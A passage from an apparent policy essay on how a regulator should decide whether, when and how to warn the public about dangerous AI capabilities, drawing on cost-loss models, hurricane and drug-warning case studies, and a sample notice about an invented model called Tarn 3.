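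### Which estimate matters most

This table gives the threshold in each case if the regulator has overestimated or underestimated r or u by a factor of two.

| Case | As estimated | r halved | r doubled | u halved | u doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 2.14 | Never publish | 0.88 | 1.36 | Never publish |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Open-weight model | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

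For voice-cloning fraud, the regulator needs to know whether families will act on a warning, which it can learn by testing a draft notice. It has little need to study copycats, because doubling u raises the threshold by only two percentage points.

For the open-weight model, both estimates matter because r and u are small and close together. An official who is 40% sure of the danger should publish if u is 2% but stay silent if it is 4%. The regulator could lower u by leaving out the model's name, but only if the people who need to protect themselves can do so without knowing which model it is.

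In the hosted case, the threshold would still be exactly 1 if the warning caused no misuse. The main reason for not publishing is therefore that too few people can act on the warning, and removing every detail from the notice to make it safe would not change that.

Some officials would consider an attack they had inspired worse than one they had failed to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a term for this kind of preference, which lets a patient give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of disease. If a regulator gives double weight to the harm it causes, the effect is the same as doubling u, and the threshold for the open-weight model rises from 0.23 to 0.60. That choice is defensible, but the regulator should state openly that it is a moral judgement, because readers could easily mistake it for an estimate of misuse.

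### What a week's wait is worth

The threshold formula compares publishing now with never publishing, but the regulator can usually also wait. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, Regnier and Harr (2006) point out that the standard cost-loss model leaves out the value of waiting for a better forecast. In their examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, decision-makers who planned around future forecasts saved up to 8% compared with those who repeatedly applied the cost-loss model.

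Suppose a week of testing would establish whether an AI danger is real. If it is not, waiting saves the regulator from a false alarm, which would have cost C + F. If it is real, waiting costs whatever net harm a warning would have prevented that week, which we can call w. The regulator should wait if:

(1 − p)(C + F) > pw

Suppose the regulator is 50% sure that the open-weight model has the dangerous capability. Waiting a week to finish testing saves an average of $1.5 million, half the $3 million cost of a false warning. If the $12 million benefit of a correct warning would be spread evenly over 50 weeks, the delay costs an average of only $0.12 million, so the regulator should finish the test. If attackers are already using the model and half the benefit would come in the first week, the delay costs an average of $3 million and the regulator should publish now. If the test has only a one-in-three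 chance of giving a clear answer, the average saving falls to $0.5 million, which still justifies waiting when the benefit is spread over 50 weeks.

For a hosted model, waiting also allows time for a repair, which brings u close to zero. A notice issued after the repair can prevent little further harm, so its main purpose is to tell people what happened.

The decision is harder when the developer is slow to fix the problem. At $4 million of harm a day, a public warning about the hosted model would break even only if the fix were at least 50 days away. If a 30-day deadline passed with the fix still ten days away, publishing would do $1.6 million more harm than good. But the regulator should usually publish at the deadline anyway, because a credible deadline that brings just one other fix forward by a day prevents $4 million of harm.

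Hurricane officials can't wait for certainty, because evacuation takes days. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* calculates that officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms. Preparing faster lets them decide later, when forecasts are more accurate. In some regions where officials must decide two or three days ahead, each six hours they cut from that lead time can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10% (Regnier 2020, *What Is Six Hours Worth?*). An AI regulator can likewise wait longer for evidence if it already has a draft notice and an up-to-date list of water companies' security managers.

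Waiting improves the evidence about an AI system only if somebody is gathering more of it. A regulator that decides to wait should be able to name the test or repair it is waiting for and the date it expects the result, and if it can't, it is probably putting off the decision.

### Tiny chances of catastrophe

Critics can object that an official could justify a warning about almost any model by imagining an outcome terrible enough to make L very large. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that an open-weight model would let a novice start a pandemic costing $100 trillion. If r is 2% and u is 1%, the warning prevents $10 million of harm on average, which is more than the $3 million that a response and a false alarm would cost together.

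But a larger L increases both the good and the harm a warning does. If r is 1% and u is 2%, the same warning causes $10 million of extra harm on average. Nobody can measure the difference between 1% and 2% for an event that has never happened, so the official doesn't know whether a warning would help or hurt. The size of the catastrophe is then a reason to look for measures that won't attract misusers, such as asking DNA synthesis firms to screen orders more strictly, rather than a reason to warn the public.

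The possibility of extreme losses is also an argument for accepting more false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives an example of a hazard, such as a hard freeze, that occurs on one day in 30. The forecaster minimizes average losses by accepting false alarms on 8% of the days without a freeze, but should accept them on 23% of those days to limit the worst losses. A country might reasonably prefer the second policy for dangers that it could not recover from. However, a forecast can't cause a freeze, and Stephenson's model has no equivalent of u. The result therefore supports more private notices and general precautions, but not necessarily more publicity about a named model.

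### Numbers nobody can measure

A more basic objection is that officials would be feeding guesses into a formula, so the result would look more precise than it is. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, says that AI threat modelling is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Estimates of p and L will therefore be poor for some time, and u is probably even harder to estimate.

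Even if an official refuses to use numbers, their decision implies some. In the fraud case, an official who is 50% sure of the danger and stays silent is acting as if fewer than 13.5% of the losses were preventable, unless they think the other figures are wrong. Once that figure is written down, a fraud specialist can dispute it. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues argue in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (2016) that an agency is on "shaky ground" if it can't quantify the losses from its warnings and submit them to outside scrutiny.

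A rough range for r is often enough to decide whether to warn. If r for voice-cloning fraud is between 10% and 30%, the threshold lies between 0.65 and 0.24. An official who is 80% sure should publish and one who is 10% sure should not, whichever end of the range is right. A better estimate of r would matter only to an official whose confidence falls between the two thresholds.

Officials who can't estimate the separate quantities can try to set the threshold by judging how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to issue a needless warning. If missing a danger is three times worse, they should warn when the probability of danger is above 25%, because at 25% there are three needless warnings for every real danger, and the harms are equal. The comparison has to include the misuse a warning might cause, or the threshold will be too low.

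The Met Office uses a simpler tool, a grid that combines the likelihood of severe weather with its impact to give a green, yellow, amber or red warning. A low chance of high-impact weather can get a higher warning than a high chance of low-impact weather. Staff can apply the grid quickly, but Economou and colleagues found that an automated version issued fewer high-level warnings than their calculation recommended for a typical user. Such a grid would also be unsafe for AI unless it accounted for misuse, because it would assign the strongest warnings to the most dangerous capabilities, even when nobody could act on the warning.

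Publishing exact estimates can help attackers. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its exact values, which may be more sensitive. A regulator could publish the formula and broad ranges, and show the exact figures to an independent reviewer.

### Precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle think that governments should act against serious dangers before the evidence is complete. The European Court of Human Rights applied this idea to public information in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case concerned an area of Campania, home to about 2.9 million people, where criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. Italy argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The court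 held that this uncertainty did not remove the state's duty to protect people's lives, and that the authorities should have given residents timely information so they could assess the risks. It also indicated that Italy should set up a public information platform, according to the court's *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025).

The ruling is a strong argument against officials staying silent for years because tests are incomplete, but it is weaker support for an immediate warning about a chatbot. The court was dealing with a danger Italy had long known about, and it gave governments wide latitude to choose their methods. A warning about a chatbot's dangerous capabilities could also help people misuse them, a risk that doesn't arise when residents are told about buried waste.

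Whether a regulator warns the public about a dangerous AI capability or stays silent, the result could be a disaster. A water company that wasn't warned might suffer an attack it could have prevented, but a public warning might give someone the idea for an attack. Neither a rule of avoiding the worst outcome nor a preference for reversible decisions settles the choice. Waiting may seem easier to reverse, since the regulator can still publish later but can't make people forget a warning. However, an attack during the delay would be just as permanent.

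Precaution does favour early action that carries little risk of misuse. A regulator with weak evidence could tell water companies to disconnect their pump controllers from the internet without naming the model that prompted the advice. C would be modest and u close to zero, so the threshold would be low.

### What people are owed when they cannot act

The formula values a warning only for the harm it prevents. Many people think a government owes its citizens the truth about serious dangers even if they can't protect themselves. People also need to know about a danger to decide whether to vote for stricter laws or stop giving money to a company whose product helps attackers.

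The issue of warning only some people arose after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people. Earlier that month, an anonymous caller had told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. The embassy in Moscow posted a notice about the threat for Americans there, but the government didn't tell the public. Investigators concluded that the call was a hoax unrelated to the bombing, but bereaved families were angry that the notice had given some people a chance to change their flights.

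Congress passed a law on threats to civil aviation in 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Information about threats to civil aviation*, officials decide case by case whether to tell the public about a threat. They must consider how specific and credible it is, whether they can counter it, whether to cancel the flight instead, and whether passengers could reduce their own risk. These factors correspond roughly to p, r and the option of a fix. The law also bars officials from warning only selected travellers unless the threat applies only to them. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule. It may tell a water company first about a flaw in the company's pumps, but it should not tell its own staff to stop using an AI assistant that leaks private files without also warning the public.

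That rule doesn't help where only a few companies can act. The most reasonable answer there is to use the formula to decide when to tell the public about a danger and in how much detail, but not whether to tell them. Customers of the hosted model could learn about the jailbreak after the fix. If a danger has no fix, the regulator can still say in general terms that it exists. People would sometimes learn of a danger late and without being told the method, which is less than some defenders of a right to know want, but voters could still judge both the company and the regulator.

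Kant proposed a test for judging when secrecy is acceptable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, he held that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. The test applies to the principle, not to every fact. Police can announce that they carry out surprise raids without announcing the date of the next one. Likewise, a regulator can publish its rule that it withholds a jailbreak until the developer fixes it or a deadline passes. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed with Kant, arguing that secrecy could sometimes make an action right and that this doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret. If a regulator followed Sidgwick and hid its rule as well as its findings, nobody could check whether it was protecting the public or the developer.

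Even a published rule can weaken over time. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that once a government may keep secrets when a threat is serious enough, each new threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold for secrecy. She gives the example of the British government using a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant minutes would always seem exceptional.

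The same could happen with AI, because officials can raise their estimate of u whenever they want to avoid publishing. A regulator can make that harder by fixing its estimates before it knows which company is involved, and by having someone outside the agency approve any later change. It can also report every three months how many findings it is withholding and how long it has held the oldest, without naming the models. If the number keeps rising, legislators will have a reason to ask the regulator for an explanation.

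## Writing, correcting and withdrawing a warning

A public warning must let a clinic manager act within minutes without helping anyone misuse the system. It should name the system and version and describe the danger in general terms. It should also explain who is exposed, what they should do, how sure the regulator is, what it has withheld and why, and when it will publish an update. The regulator must then be willing to change the warning. The FDA, for example, kept a boxed warning on the stop-smoking drug varenicline for seven years before a large trial led it to remove the box.

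### A model notice

Suppose the invented open-weight model that helps with hacking is called Tarn 3, and the regulator confirmed the finding about it in February. After giving the makers of vulnerable equipment two weeks' private notice, the regulator could publish this warning.

> **Tarn 3 can help people break into poorly protected computer networks.** This notice, issued on Monday 8 March at 10 a.m., covers Tarn 3, released on 2 February, and modified copies of it. By Friday 12 March, any organisation with equipment that people can log in to over the internet, including clinics, schools and water companies, should disconnect equipment that does not need the internet, install missing security updates on the rest after trying them on a few machines, and require a second login check for remote access. If someone else maintains your systems, they should receive this notice from you today.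 If you run Tarn 3 yourself, it should be able to reach only the systems it needs. People who use apps built on Tarn 3 for writing or translation do not need to act, because giving up the apps would not protect them from an attacker. Tarn 3 broke into 12 of 40 practice networks, while the best older model we tested broke into 3. Nobody was defending these networks, so real ones may be harder to enter. We think it is 80% to 95% likely that Tarn 3 gives attackers substantial new help. We know of no attack that has used it. We have left out the methods, and the equipment that Tarn 3 attacked most successfully, because attackers could use both. The manufacturers have these details. An independent expert has read the full results and agrees with this summary. The developer accepts the test results but believes that most companies' defences would stop these attacks. We will publish an update on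 Monday 22 March at 10 a.m., or the same day if we learn of an attack.

The model's name is the riskiest part of the notice. Organisations could follow the three numbered instructions without it, but businesses that run Tarn 3 need to know that the notice concerns them. Even if naming the model doubled the extra misuse and so raised the threshold probability to 60%, the regulator's lowest estimate of 80% would still justify publishing the name. If the regulator had been only 50% sure, it should have left the name out.

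Warnings can also affect people they aren't meant for, as the FDA's antidepressant warning affected older adults, so the warning includes a paragraph for people who don't need to act. A clinic that uses Tarn 3 to translate leaflets should be able to tell within a minute that it can keep using it.

### Pairing the danger with an instruction

Public health researchers have long argued about whether frightening people works. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) combined 248 comparisons from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The paper reports effects as d, the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

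| Type of message | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Assures people that they can act or that acting will work | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| No such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends something people must keep doing | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

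An effect of 0.43 means that the average person who got the message scored higher than about 67% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.21 means about 58%. So the model notice lists one-time jobs with a deadline, such as disconnecting a machine by Friday, and doesn't include requests to "stay alert". It also isn't as frightening as it could be, because fear beyond a moderate amount seems to add nothing, although only 21 comparisons tested that.

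Messages that stressed both how serious a danger was and how likely it was to affect the reader had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for messages that stressed neither. This is a reason for warnings to name the types of organisation affected, such as clinics, schools and water companies, because a school secretary may not realise that "organisations with internet-facing equipment" includes the school.

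The studies that used reassuring instructions may have differed from the others in further ways, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. Individual experiments have had conflicting results. In a 2009 study by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, frightening messages had no effect on intentions when they gave people little confidence that they could act, and an effect of 0.81 when they gave people more confidence. But in a much smaller study from 1987, the message with no assurance did best.

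People can also agree with a message without acting on it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that the frightening version made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. A regulator therefore can't use an effect of 0.43 to estimate how many water companies will disconnect their pumps.

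Researchers disagree about how people react when they are frightened and can do nothing about the danger. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that people reacted most defensively, for example by avoiding the subject, when they felt strong fear and had little confidence in the remedy. Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired overall. Both results could be right, because a message can make some readers defensive and still persuade more people than it puts off.

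Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, distinguish between leaving out advice and casting doubt on it. An AI regulator may have to cast doubt. Telling households that a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, and that they can't do anything about it, is honest but comes closer to the condition that worried Witte and Allen. The regulator should at least tell them who is acting on their behalf, and by when.

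### Putting numbers on doubt

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

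| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number (d) | Effect on trust in the source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range lowered trust very little, while the vague sentence lowered it considerably more. Adding the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty. The researchers then tried a range in a live article on the BBC News website, and among 1,531 readers it reduced trust in neither the figure nor the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for Covid-19 figures. Among 10,519 people, a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

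These experiments concerned the precision of a statistic, not whether a danger existed. Some of a regulator's doubts, such as whether real companies' defences would stop Tarn 3, can't sensibly be expressed as a numerical range. The regulator has to put those doubts into words and accept that readers will trust the finding a little less, which is appropriate when the finding is uncertain. Hamburg's officials would have been better off doing this in 2011 than confidently blaming Spanish cucumbers.

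How a notice expresses the size of a danger also affects readers. In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues combined 35 studies of different ways to present risks. People found a treatment's benefit more persuasive when it was described as a relative reduction, such as "halves the risk", than as an absolute change. The difference was large, at 0.66 standard deviations. So the model notice gives the counts for Tarn 3 and the older model instead of calling Tarn 3 "four times as good at hacking".

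A plain layout also helps. In a trial published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch showed one group advertisements for two heartburn drugs with the usual small print, and another group the same advertisements with a simple table of benefits and side effects instead. Of those who saw the table, 68% chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print.

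### The same finding, badly written

A press office in a hurry might turn the Tarn 3 finding into this.

> **URGENT: Free AI can hack almost anyone**
>
> Experts warn that Tarn 3, the most powerful hacking AI ever given away, makes criminals four times more effective. It can break into 30.0% of company networks. Thousands of people are already searching for "Tarn 3 unfiltered", a version with its safety features removed. Everyone should remain vigilant.

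A notice that tells the public to "remain vigilant" raises alarm without giving anyone a specific action to take. The instruction has no end date, and a school secretary can't tell whether they have followed it. The notice also addresses everyone, so a water company has no more reason to respond than a pensioner does.

The search phrase is worse because it leads misusers straight to the most dangerous copies. Anyone drafting a notice should search online for each distinctive phrase in it and delete those that lead to the tool or the method. "Thousands of people are already searching" also makes the misuse sound normal, and "most powerful" advertises the product.

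The figure of 30.0% implies more precision than 12 successes in 40 attempts can support. Those results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%, and even that range applies only to similar practice networks that nobody was defending. The phrase "four times more effective" compares two models' test results and doesn't measure how much Tarn 3 helps criminals.

### Seven years of a warning on varenicline

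The FDA approved varenicline in 2006. Doctors and patients then reported depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts among people taking it, and in 2009 the agency added a boxed warning. According to *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients*, nearly half of the people in those reports had a psychiatric history, and 42% were taking psychiatric drugs. Quitting smoking can itself worsen mood, so it was unclear from the reports whether the drug was to blame.

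Quarterly prescriptions fell by about three-quarters, from a peak of roughly 2 million at the end of 2007 to 531,000 in early 2014. Gaballa and colleagues, whom the article cites, estimated that the decline led to 17,000 avoidable deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. That figure needs caution because the decline began more than a year before the boxed warning, so the warning can't have caused all of it, and some smokers will have quit by other means.

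The FDA required the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to test the suspicion properly. Their trial, EAGLES, ran from November 2011 to January 2015 at 140 centres in 16 countries, according to *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES*. Researchers randomly assigned smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo, and neither the smokers nor their doctors knew which treatment anyone was getting. *Tobacco use disorder in patients with other mental disorders* reports that the trial included 8,144 smokers and found no significant increase in psychiatric side effects from varenicline or bupropion. Varenicline also helped more people quit than bupropion, the patch or the placebo did.

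*Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) points out that "no significant increase" can mean that a drug is harmless or that a trial was too small to detect the harm. Among smokers without a psychiatric disorder, 1.3% of those on varenicline had one of the side effects being studied, compared with 2.4% of those on the placebo. Among smokers with a disorder, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%. The trial therefore gives good reassurance for smokers without a disorder, but it can't rule out an increase of up to about 3.6 percentage points for those with one.

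In September 2016 the FDA presented the results to outside advisers at a public meeting, and 10 of the 19 voted to remove the boxed warning. The following month Davies and Thomas (2016), in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*, argued that readers would take the box to mean that varenicline caused the side effects, a claim the evidence no longer supported. The FDA removed the box in December.

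The FDA was right to order a trial that could prove its warning wrong, but the trial didn't begin until two years after the boxed warning appeared. An AI regulator can move much faster, because running the same tasks on other models takes days. Before it publishes a warning, it should plan the test most likely to overturn its finding, and it should include the expected date of the result in the notice.

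### Removing the hormone therapy warning

In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with another hormone, partly because they believed it prevented heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a study of more than 26,000 women, linked two types of hormone pill to higher rates of stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. The FDA put a boxed warning on every oestrogen product, and use fell among women of all ages.

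On 10 November 2025 the agency announced that it would remove most of that warning from more than 20 products. It had a reasonable scientific case. The women in the study were 63 on average and took a formulation that doctors now rarely prescribe. *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reports a new analysis that found no extra heart risk for women in their fifties, a higher risk for women in their seventies and unclear results for those in between. Vaginal creams had carried the same boxed warning as the pills, although they deliver much lower doses. JoAnn Manson, a Harvard researcher who worked on the original study, welcomed the change because the box "scares everyone away".

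Many of the critics objected to how the agency had made its decision. It didn't convene one of its standing advisory committees, which Commissioner Marty Makary called "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". More than 75 clinicians and researchers had asked for a formal committee meeting, according to PharmedOut, a Georgetown University project that scrutinises drug marketing. Makary had instead invited a dozen doctors and researchers to a meeting in July. Experts told Inside Health Policy that almost all the panelists stood to gain financially if the warning was removed (*FDA To Proceed With 'Expert Panels' Amid HRT Conflict Concerns*, 2025). Nine former members of the board that had monitored the study's safety wrote that "no panelist expressed an opposing view". *Outrage of the Month* (Zeldes and Steinbrook, 2026) adds that by late February the FDA did not appear to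 have published the literature review on which it based the decision.

Officials also oversold the drugs. HHS, the US health department, announced that women who start early may cut their risk of heart disease "by as much as 50%" and of Alzheimer's by 35%, but didn't give the original risk of either. When it described the 2002 study, it mentioned a non-significant rise in breast cancer but not the strokes or blood clots. Nanette Santoro, another of the study's researchers, supported removing the box but told Scientific American (*FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*) that the evidence didn't really support these wider benefits.

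A woman who reads that the warning has been removed may conclude that the risks have gone too. The FDA kept a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body, and the other risks are still listed further down the label. But the reminder that women who have had breast cancer should not take such products came from a cancer doctors' society, quoted by Consultant360 (2025).

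The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026 and three more on 30 October, again without an advisory committee, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). Demand for oestrogen patches rose so much that some women couldn't find them, even though manufacturers had doubled production within a year. According to Urology Times (2026), the agency attributed the demand partly to the label changes. Withdrawing a warning can disrupt a market as much as issuing one, so the regulator should ask suppliers beforehand whether they could meet the extra demand.

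The FDA's decision was probably right for most healthy women in their fifties. It would have persuaded more doctors if the FDA had published its review and let opponents question it in public, as the agency did with varenicline. A regulator needs at least as much evidence to withdraw a warning as to issue one, because people who have relied on the warning will drop their precautions.

### Correcting a notice about an AI system

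An AI notice can go out of date for several reasons, and readers need to know which one applies.

| What has changed | What the regulator should publish |
|---|---|
| The finding was wrong | A retraction as prominent as the warning, explaining the mistake and clearing the developer |
| The developer has fixed a hosted model | The date of the fix, who tested it and whether users still need to do anything |
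| Rival models can now do the same | A broader notice that replaces the old one |
| Attackers have started using the capability | A same-day update with the most urgent precautions |
| The advice is causing trouble | New instructions, sent first to everyone who received the old ones |

If rival models catch up with Tarn 3, attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and Tarn 3's developer could fairly ask the regulator to withdraw the notice. But a headline saying the warning is over would mislead a water company, which now faces the same danger from more sources. Instead of withdrawing the notice, the regulator should remove Tarn 3's name from it and keep the advice.

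The regulator should send corrections through the same channels as the warning, including the suppliers and trade associations that passed it on. It should keep the original text online with changes marked and dated. If it silently edits the page, a hospital that printed the first version won't know anything has changed.

### What to measure afterwards

The regulator should record the normal level of each measure before it publishes the notice, because it will be too late afterwards. It should also write down beforehand which results would make it revise the notice. For Tarn 3, the plan might look like this (the thresholds are invented).

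| Measure | How to count it | Date | Result that triggers revision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Telephone 200 clinics, schools and water companies | 11 March | Fewer than half have seen the notice | Resend it through suppliers and trade associations |
| Action taken | Scan the internet for exposed equipment | 15 March | The number has fallen by less than 5% | Ask why, and simplify the instructions |
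| Searches | Track searches for the model's name with words for unrestricted copies | Daily | Three times the normal level for a week | Remove the name from the headline, and ask search engines and hosting sites to act |
| Misuse | Collect reports from police, security companies and victims | Daily | One confirmed attack | Warn the likely targets that day |
| Lost beneficial use | Ask app makers how many customers have left | 22 March | A fall of more than 10% among people who did not need to act | Publish a clarification and contact the app makers |

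The regulator can count exposed machines by scanning the internet, whereas toy companies have to rely on owners to report back. Suppose 10,000 machines are exposed, and the number normally falls by 1% a week. If it falls by 6% in the week after the notice, the notice probably caused about five percentage points of that drop. But the notice won't have prevented 5% of the harm if attackers move on to the other 9,400 machines.

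Misuse reports are harder to interpret because a notice prompts organisations to check their records, so reports may rise even if attacks don't. The regulator should sort reports by the date of the attack, not the date of the report. If reports triple but most concern attacks from before 8 March, organisations are finding old misuse. Searches are also ambiguous, since journalists and worried customers type the same words as criminals.

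Official figures can also miss what people experience. During the patch shortage, patients and doctors complained that the FDA's shortage database didn't reflect the problems they saw in pharmacies, according to CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action* (2026). Clinics may stop using a translation app weeks before the developer's quarterly figures show it, and a regulator could find out sooner by calling a few of them.

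A regulator could learn more by testing the same notice from two senders. It could send the letter itself to half of the water companies, chosen at random, and have the firm that maintains their pumps send it to the other half. After three days it could compare how many machines each group had disconnected, then use the more effective sender for every company that hadn't responded. Every company would still get a warning, and the regulator would have a measured response rate to use in its next decision.

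Each notice should also expire, perhaps three months after publication, unless a named official renews it and publishes the reasons. For Tarn 3, that official would have to rerun the 40 practice networks with the newest models, since by June another model may be the most dangerous one that people can download.
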